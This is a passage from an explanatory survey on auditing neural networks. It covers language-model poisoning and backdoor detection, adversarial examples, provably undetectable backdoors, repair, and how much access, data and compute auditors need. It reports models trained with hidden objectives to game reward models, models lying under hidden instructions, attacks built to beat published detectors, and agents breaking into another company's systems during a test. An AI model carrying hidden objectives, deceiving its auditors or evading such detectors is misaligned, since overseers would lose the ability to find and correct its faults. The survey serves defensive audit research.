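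In five other tasks, language models had to judge whether a network lacked a skill or had it but was blocked from using it. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. An auditor looking for hidden abilities would need to make this distinction, and a high score on the reading tasks does not show that a language model can make it.

### Picking out a poisoned language model

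Goworek and colleagues ran the test closest to a real audit. They trained pairs of 190-million-parameter language models and poisoned one model in each pair with the gibberish backdoor from Souly and colleagues' poisoning study. Astra could open the weight files but could not run code. The researchers told it that one model in the pair was poisoned and asked which.

They repeated the test with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Some gave a model a malicious persona, such as a liar or a scammer, and others contained a backdoor. In each case Astra had to tell the bad adapter from a harmless one.

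| What was wrong | Astra's correct choices | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poison mixed into the whole of training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poison in further training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious persona in an adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Backdoor in an adapter, high effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Backdoor in an adapter, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Seven out of ten is weak evidence, as Goworek and colleagues say. The stronger results also need care, because the ten attempts in the first row all used the same pair of models, and the 32 attempts with personas used only four adapters. These results show that Astra was not guessing on these files, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

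Astra never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the model that was poisoned throughout training, it noticed that the weights for some very rare tokens had changed, while in the clean model they still looked random. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they had probably appeared in the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. A backdoor that made the model write ordinary German would probably not change the weights for such rare tokens.

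For the model poisoned at the end, Astra mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing too early, which was also wrong. The task was easier than a real audit in another way, because an auditor usually has one model, no clean copy to compare it with, and no assurance that anything is wrong.

### Models millions of times larger

According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the networks in the original post are thousands of times smaller than Astra. GPT-3 is about 50 million times larger than the network of 3,457 weights on which Astra became unreliable without tools. Language models are quickly getting better at reading weights, since Goworek and colleagues found that the late-2025 models they tested could hardly do it at all. But even a large improvement would leave most of the gap in size between that network and GPT-3.

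A large network's weights take up so much text that a language model could read only samples of them. The more compact of Kundu's text formats takes about 2.6 tokens per weight, so GPT-3's weights would fill about 460 billion tokens, roughly 1.5 times the length of its training text, and Mistral Large 4's would fill about 2.8 trillion. In the Turing Institute's test, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, ran out of turns in some attempts after reading about 10 million tokens, at most about 1 per cent of the two models it was comparing.

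The weights that Astra read best are also a small part of a large model. In the games it relied on first-layer weights attached to labelled inputs, and in the poisoned language model on weights attached to particular tokens, which have labels too. About 0.6 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion weights have such labels.

Even a perfect list of features would not make the remaining weights easy to read. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, discusses the idea that the connections between features are also in superposition, which produces "interference weights". The earlier example of three medical facts in two units shows how this could happen. Recent surgery changes the total for kidney disease by −0.5, but only because the directions for all three facts have to share a plane. Someone who had only the weights could easily mistake this for something the network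 had learned about surgery and kidneys.

With code, language models can already analyse somewhat larger networks. Kundu let Opus 5.5 use Python on text models with 7.1 million weights, and in all 15 runs its answer included the attention head that copies earlier text. Opus found the head by multiplying weight matrices together, a method researchers had published years before. Goworek and colleagues suggest that language models could take over many of the repetitive steps in interpretability research, even if they are no better at it than people. This would help most with mechanisms that researchers already know how to recognise, such as the copying head, which does much the same job in every model that has one. A backdoor can have any trigger and cause any behaviour, so a method that finds one may miss the next.

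## Vulnerabilities that inspection can miss

A network can pass every test an auditor runs and still fail on an input she did not try, even one that differs from a tested input by too little for anyone to notice.

### Small changes to many inputs

A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If somebody may change every input by up to ε, the output can shift by as much as

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

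where |w| is the size of a weight without its sign. The shift is this large when each input with a positive weight goes up and each input with a negative weight goes down, because all the small effects then push the output the same way.

Suppose every weight has a size of 0.1 and ε is 0.05, so each input contributes 0.005. The table compares the worst case with the typical result of moving every input up or down at random, which makes most of the effects cancel out. The last row has as many inputs as the image classifier VGGNet16.

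| Inputs | Largest possible shift | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 150,528 | 753 | 1.9 |

An auditor who tested the 1,000-input model with random noise would usually see shifts about a thirtieth as large as the worst case, and might well conclude that the model was stable.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so the arithmetic for a linear model applies to it over short distances, with the gradient of the output in place of the weights. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a model's answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) traces the discovery of the problem to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. Later studies found it in many kinds of classifiers.

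The table counts inputs, not parameters. A model with more parameters may have the same number of inputs as a smaller one, and may have learned to ignore small disturbances. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether larger models are more robust.

### Whether larger models are more robust

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average success rate of attacks on image models fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50 per cent for small models to below 15 per cent for the largest. However, that average covers random disturbances, masks and corrupted pictures, not changes calculated to do the most damage. As the linear example shows, a model can withstand random changes and still be very sensitive to calculated ones. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because the fitted line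 would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters.

Larger language models also lose less performance when researchers split text into tokens in an unusual way, though the improvement with size is smaller. The text looks the same to a human reader. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), the relative loss of performance fell from 14.65 to 10.84 per cent as models grew, with most of the improvement between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

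*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models on prompts that contained worked examples, some with wrong answers. Models with greater capacity tolerated more wrong examples. But when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, wrong examples did little harm because models relied heavily on prior knowledge, an effect the paper calls "pseudo-robustness". A model can therefore get a good robustness score just because it ignored the part of the input that the researchers changed.

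Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were not consistently harder to fool when they were larger. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and inserting misleading sentences worked better on larger models.

Larger models seem to withstand accidental damage and some crude tampering better, but these studies give an auditor little reason to expect that size also protects a model from someone who searches for its weakest point.

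### Behaviour that depends on a rare phrase

An adversarial example starts from an input the auditor could have thought of, but other faults, such as backdoors, can depend on a phrase she would never guess. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and trying each once at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years. A trigger can be longer than three tokens. The poisoning experiments showed that a few hundred planted documents may be enough to create a simple backdoor.

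Some faults of this kind are unintentional. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence agency IARPA launched in 2019. They found that models can pick up false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much like planted triggers. These "natural trojans" also made detectors raise false alarms on models that nobody had tampered with.

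The programme's teams settled on two ways of detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast but became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the suspicious behaviour. It takes more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

A detector's performance depends on how reliably the trigger works. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. An attacker who gets many chances may be satisfied with a trigger that works only occasionally, so a perfect score on reliable triggers offers only limited reassurance.

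### What the newest detectors look for

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects outputs under 510 different settings.
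2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the prompt alone would produce.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they show these signs.

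The scanner often does not have to recover the exact trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for a trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore also scores several clean fine-tuned models and looks for the token whose score is most unusual compared with theirs. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which never found a trigger in the weights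 it read, had no clean models to compare them with.

Other detectors use activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, the second model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models differ most. Prompts on topics close to the trigger also stand out, which can hint at what the trigger is.

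An auditor with only black-box access has less evidence to work with. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether feeding each of a model's outputs back to it as the next input would lead the conversation to a trigger. On four of six models, this worked better than repeating the same prompt, but on one of the other two, neither method found anything.

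### Hit rates and false alarms

The table gives the main published results. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports those for the Microsoft scanner.

| Detector | What the auditor needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned models | A trigger token in 14 of 14 models | 2 of 6 clean models, or none after an adjustment for scale |
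| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Black-box access | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |

Haselhorst and colleagues report how well their method ranks prompts, not how many models it classifies correctly. They tested eight models with backdoors on 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. One version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers used a language model to write the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they did ask it for a few groups on topics close to the triggers. An auditor whose prompts are less related to the triggers might find less evidence of a backdoor.

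The samples of clean models are small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could be a nuisance. If 10 of the 10,000 models in a public collection were poisoned, a scanner with that rate and the hit rate of 36 in 41 would find about nine of the poisoned models and wrongly flag about 100 clean ones.

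The Microsoft scanner's 36 successes all came from a task in which the trigger produces a fixed sentence. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that triggers with more varied effects, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained, though their method could strengthen that evidence.

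Khilar's results come from models with a few hundred million parameters and one artificial task. Khilar also tested attacks designed with knowledge of how the detector worked, and found two that reduced its success to zero without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one such attack on their own method and report that it could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. One failed attack is modest evidence that the method is robust, because someone may find a better attack.

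The benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports less encouraging results than most of the individual papers. Some of the techniques it tested could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. The searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that nobody planted but that make a model ignore its safety training. A jailbreak is a real fault, but an auditor who finds one may stop looking before finding the backdoor.

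A detector can also check each input while the model is in use, without first establishing whether the model is poisoned. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes one that almost always ranked inputs with a simple trigger as more suspicious than ordinary inputs, scoring 0.987 to 0.992 on a model with 8 billion parameters, where 0.5 would be guessing. With a more complex trigger, it remained nearly perfect, while two other methods that examine activations were close to guessing. The hospital could use such a detector to hold back suspicious records, although an attacker would then have a reason to design triggers that evade it.

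### Backdoors that no practical audit could find

Better detectors may not be enough, because some backdoors are provably hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways a backdoor can be undetectable.

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one.
- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two models apart even when it has the complete description of the model, including every weight.

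Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from people who can only query it, and in certain networks with a single layer of randomly chosen units, even from people who can inspect the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors can also be hidden from people who inspect the weights in a large class of deep feedforward networks.

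These results also limit what an auditor can conclude about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If someone could plant undetectable backdoors in them, a backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, but no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

The 2022 proofs rule out efficient detection but leave open detection with unlimited computing time. As with the NP-completeness of verification, this exception is of little practical use to an auditor, whose time is limited.

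It is less clear what the proofs imply for language models. Khilar points out that they assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, whereas many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this second kind of attacker is limited, because if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct what it learned. Khilar's own results partly support this. One of the successful attacks suppressed the trace that the detector measures, but in all eight models trained that way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the layers the detector had scanned, though no longer overall. Such a small experiment can't show that the same is true of a model with a trillion parameters.

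### Removing a fault without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that she cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs even when nobody can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of possible inputs. To find 24 + 58, a user picks a random number, say 31, and asks the program for 24 + 31 and 58 − 31. She then asks it to add the two answers, 55 and 27, which gives 82. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so if she repeats the procedure with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct. (The sums wrap round at a fixed limit, as on a clock, so any random number will do.) An attacker who had corrupted only the sum 24 + 58 would gain nothing, because she would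 almost never ask for it directly.

This works because addition has a known structure that links the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues' methods need a similar structure in the true answers the model is supposed to learn. One method removes every backdoor if the truth is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The others protect one chosen input at a time, with high probability, if the truth is close to a linear or polynomial function. They assume nothing about the model that the defender could not check, and need only black-box access to it.

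If the true risk of readmission were nearly a linear function of the patient's record, the hospital could use such a method without knowing whether its vendor was honest. The method does not extend to chatbots, because nobody has a comparable formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work in practice.

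A simpler defence is to run the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and take the most common answer. This can cancel out small changes to the input, but only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes may be. It also fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers for everything near the chosen input, since the model will then get the noisy copies wrong too.

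### Repairing a fault with no known location

A developer who discovers a fault usually wants to correct it in the existing model. She has to find which weights to change, and the weights that reveal the fault may not be the ones that cause it.

Khilar restored the pre-fine-tuning values of every weight that the detector had scanned, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. In a 32-layer model, the backdoor depended on the first eight layers together but not on any single block of four. The behaviour was apparently redundant, so it continued when one part was removed.

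*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap with sparse autoencoders. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some autoencoder features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features from the activations that pass between layers did suppress the switch.

A developer can also try to remove the fault with further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

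Even when a known trigger stops working, others may remain. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search of poisoned models for inputs that produced harmful answers. Most of the triggers found were meaningless strings that did not resemble the planted ones. On 712 harmful questions, the average success rate of these strings was less than 5 per cent lower than that of the originals. Some may have been jailbreaks and not part of the backdoor, but a developer who retested only the original trigger would miss them all.

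### Testing a repair for side effects

Developers test a repair by measuring how often the fault occurs and how well the model does its ordinary work, before and after the repair. *BackFlush* (2026) shows why both measures are necessary, because two versions of its repair would have looked successful on the first alone. The untreated models followed their triggers 95 to 99 per cent of the time. One version reduced this to between 1 and 4 per cent, but raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, to between 10 and 14. The other cut the trigger rate to below 1 per cent with a perplexity of about 6, which the paper describes as normal.

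The IARPA programme gave each repair a single score that rose if the repair suppressed the trigger and fell if it reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains.

An average can also hide the damage. If a repair lowered the overall accuracy of the hospital's network by one percentage point, the loss might be one point for everyone, or 25 points for a group that makes up 4 per cent of patients and nothing for everyone else. The hospital would have to check accuracy separately for each group it cares about, and it would still miss a side effect in a group nobody thought to check.

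### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Opacity has mostly helped the attacker so far, but it can also hinder him. Without the weights of the hospital's model, he can't directly compute the gradient that shows how to alter a record, which is an argument for keeping models secret.

Opacity protects a model from attackers less than it seems to. Even if the weights of a linear model with 1,000 inputs are secret, someone with black-box access could work them all out from 1,001 queries by changing one input at a time. Deep networks are harder to copy this way because their slopes differ between regions of the input space. But an attacker can exploit a network without understanding it. They can use a gradient to find which way to change each input without knowing why the change works, and if they poison the training data, training finds the weights for them.

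Secrecy also makes defense harder. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model that customers can reach only over the internet. The black-box method can, but it found triggers in only about one in 50 attempts.

Openness also helps attackers. Anyone who downloads a model can study its weak points in private, or plant a backdoor in a copy and offer it to others. Attackers can also train against published detectors, as Khilar demonstrated. Khilar accepts this risk on Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A detector that depends on secrecy could fail without warning once its method leaked.

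Some secrecy is still useful. The IARPA programme published data sets and a leaderboard but kept its test models hidden. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the training examples their designers received, which is a good reason to keep the final test examples secret.

None of these studies measures whether publishing a model's weights prevents more attacks than it enables, and the answer probably depends on the type of vulnerability. The person who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, so keeping the weights secret mainly hinders people who might discover the backdoor. An attacker using adversarial examples gains more from seeing the weights because he can use them to calculate an attack directly, while a defender with the same access still has no complete fix.

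## What access, data and computing power give an auditor

The methods an auditor can use depend on what the developer gives her. Disclosure would end what Burrell calls secrecy but, as the hospital example showed, it can reveal only what somebody at the company already knows. An outsider might still discover some of what the company doesn't know, given access to the network, enough data about its behaviour and the computing power to analyse both.

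### What developers disclose

Most large developers publish less than half of what researchers ask them for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about the making, properties and use of their main model. The average was 40.69, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

| Companies | Average score |
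|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average in 2024 was 58. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the criteria and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, which may explain part of the fall. But at least six companies from the previous edition lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and some withheld facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

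Companies reveal least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people use the model. xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, share nothing about their data or about risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the test questions, so an outsider can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers.

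A model's architecture is easier to learn about when the company offers the weights for download, since nobody can run them without knowing the architecture. Yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose main models have downloadable weights, averaged only 30. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that few developers release their training code, and that the most common way to release a model in 2025 was through an online interface, which limits what users can do with the model.

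### What the law can demand

A regulator may see documents that the public does not. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method, the data and the test results. The company must also publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

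Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce these rules with fines. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover weights, though it does not mention them. The powers would not help the hospital, because its network does only one job and is therefore not a general-purpose model. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which can include medical software, do not apply yet.

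California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the definition is narrow. It centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

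### Why querying a model may not be enough

Laws and policies that call for audits often do not specify how much the auditor may see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the level of access matters a great deal. When they wrote, the known outside audits of leading models had been mainly black-box, and they thought this might become the standard.

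An auditor who can only send queries to a system can find faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. She also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request, which matters if another company later uses the same model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

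With white-box access, the auditor can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and interpretability methods to look for the cause. She can fine-tune the model to test which abilities a thief or a careless customer could recover. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a small number of harmful examples may be enough to bring it back.

Black-box auditors can get some of the benefits of white-box access. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. They take this as evidence for white-box methods, and it is, but it also shows that an outsider with a good substitute model can find effective attacks on a closed one.

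One of their examples is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations and look for flattery. If she also has the model's activations, she can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adapting to that information, and this would be stronger evidence than many conversations without flattery. Such a result would be rare, though, because a capable model is likely to represent the user's politics even if it never panders to them. A classifier may also fail because it is too weak.

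Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. This material helps an auditor decide what to test. If the hospital's vendor had noted that its software replaces missing blood results with zeros, an auditor who read the note would test that first, while an auditor with only the model's fifty million unlabelled weights might never think of it.

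Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every audit needs at least black-box access. Queries work on every kind of model, and the answers reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum an audit needs may not be sufficient. Neither paper measures how much each further degree of access improves an audit.

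### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access. An auditor who sees a model's weights could leak them, and a competitor or a criminal could then run the model without having paid to train it. Training data and logs may contain personal information. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which researchers used queries to recover training text or to train an imitation of the model. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also worry that a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

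They propose three kinds of protection:

- The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the auditor run white-box analyses remotely. She can develop her tests on a mock version of the model first.
- The auditor works at the developer's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
- Contracts and laws forbid leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

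Remote analysis is hard to secure because quantities that look harmless may reveal a model's weights. A small sample of the weights reveals little, but someone who knows the activations and also receives the products of weights and activations could work out the weights by division. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests, and they call the design of interfaces for remote analysis an open research problem.

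They think these measures could reduce the risk to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees. That seems fair for trade secrets, which employees often take to competitors. The comparison with nuclear inspectors is less reassuring because model weights, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a portable drive, and a developer can't take them back once they leak.

### An auditing game

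In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested how much access helps auditors. They trained a language model to pursue a secret aim and asked teams who did not know the aim to discover it. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, but they have flaws. The model's secret aim was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it.

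Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but a single team's failure is weak evidence. The successful teams also had two advantages, so the outcome does not show which mattered more. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and cleverly designed queries. The searches were unusually easy because Marks and colleagues had taught the model about the flaws partly through documents that described them. Training data would not contain such descriptions of a fault that arose by accident.

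Later work suggests a smaller advantage, at least for catching lies. Goyal and colleagues report that Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that lie detectors that use a model's internals did only weakly better than detectors that use only its text.

### Measuring what each resource is worth

Goyal and colleagues ask more broadly whether an auditor who can't get more access could make up for it with more data or computing power. In their experiments, the auditor is a small neural network called a probe. They train it to answer an audit question from the information they allow it, then repeat the training with different amounts of access, data and computing power.

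At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the audited model's answer. The next level adds the numerical score behind the answer or, for a language model, the probabilities of its words. Further levels add the activations of hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. Data means the number of queries, and computing power means the number of parameters in the probe.

| Audit question | Audited models | Queries | Probe parameters |
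|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24–72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 per model | 1,200–30,000 |

#### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another:

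Δ = |average of f(x) for group 1 − average of f(x) for group 0|

Suppose the hospital's network flagged 30 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women for a longer stay, a gap of 8 percentage points. If an auditor estimated the gap by counting flags among 50 men and 50 women, chance would typically shift her estimate by about 9 points, which is more than the gap itself. With 5,000 of each, it would shift by about 0.9 points. Seeing the network's activations for the original 100 patients would not increase her sample size.

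The probes showed the same pattern. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits Liu and Yang's finding that seeing the weights added nothing once Astra could query a small network freely.

#### Faked answers

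An auditor who queries a model assumes that the developer reports its actual output. In the second task, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input and passes off the result as the answer to the auditor's query. The experimenters made this hard to detect by choosing the input most similar to the auditor's on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The hospital's vendor could do this to hide a bias. When the auditor asked about one patient, the vendor would send the prediction for a similar patient whom the network treats differently. The reply would be a believable "yes" or "no", and the auditor could not tell from it which patient the network had processed.

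Probes that saw only the answer did no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had. They scored about 0.50 on a scale where 1 means always ranking a faked answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Adding the numerical score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first by 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still carries details of the patient that later layers have discarded. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

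These figures average only about 0.69, so full access to the activations did not make the audit reliable. The experiment applies to the common situation in which the developer runs the model and sends back the results. The problem would largely disappear if the auditor could run the weights herself, because she would not have to trust the developer's report.

#### Lies, and an exchange between resources

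For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. In the training examples, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Each probe gets a score for how well it ranks lies above honest replies. The table gives the average scores. The first average is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

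| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer closest to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues plot such results as level curves, like the contour lines on a map. Each curve joins the combinations of resources that give an equally good audit. If a curve slopes, an auditor can replace some of one resource with more of another. If it runs parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

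In the table, an auditor with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts does almost as well as one with a single hidden layer and 100 transcripts. On average, seeing one layer's activations helps slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. A developer that refuses to reveal any activations could therefore offer thousands of extra transcripts and leave the auditor almost as well off as with one layer and 100 transcripts. But she could not reach 0.98 this way within the range tested.

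How well extra transcripts can make up for a lack of access to hidden layers differs between models. With only the text, the score was 0.78 for the Mistral model and 0.91 for Gemma. For Mistral, deeper layers kept adding to the score, and extra transcripts could fully replace the hidden layers. For the other models, nearly all the gain came from the first hidden layer given to the probe, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

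#### Unfamiliar lies

Real auditors do not know in advance what kind of lie they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model's false claim not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful plans. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

In one test, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. The probes did best with the text and the word probabilities, and somewhat worse when they also had access to hidden layers. For probes with that access, more data tended to lower scores, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Only increasing the size of the probes helped consistently, and it raised scores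 by just 0.03.

A likely explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive. Activations contain a lot of detail about that instruction, and a probe given more of this detail can fit more closely to a clue that is missing from other lies. The 0.98 is therefore much less reassuring to an auditor. Access gives her more evidence, but she also needs examples that resemble the fault she is looking for.

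#### How far the results carry

Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers with five inputs and, by the layer sizes given, 865 parameters each. Nobody knows whether the same trade-offs between access, data and computing power hold for a fairness audit of a chatbot. The level curves also show the best of 64 runs on the test examples, so they somewhat overstate how well an auditor with one attempt could expect to do. On the other hand, a future probe may get more from the same resources.

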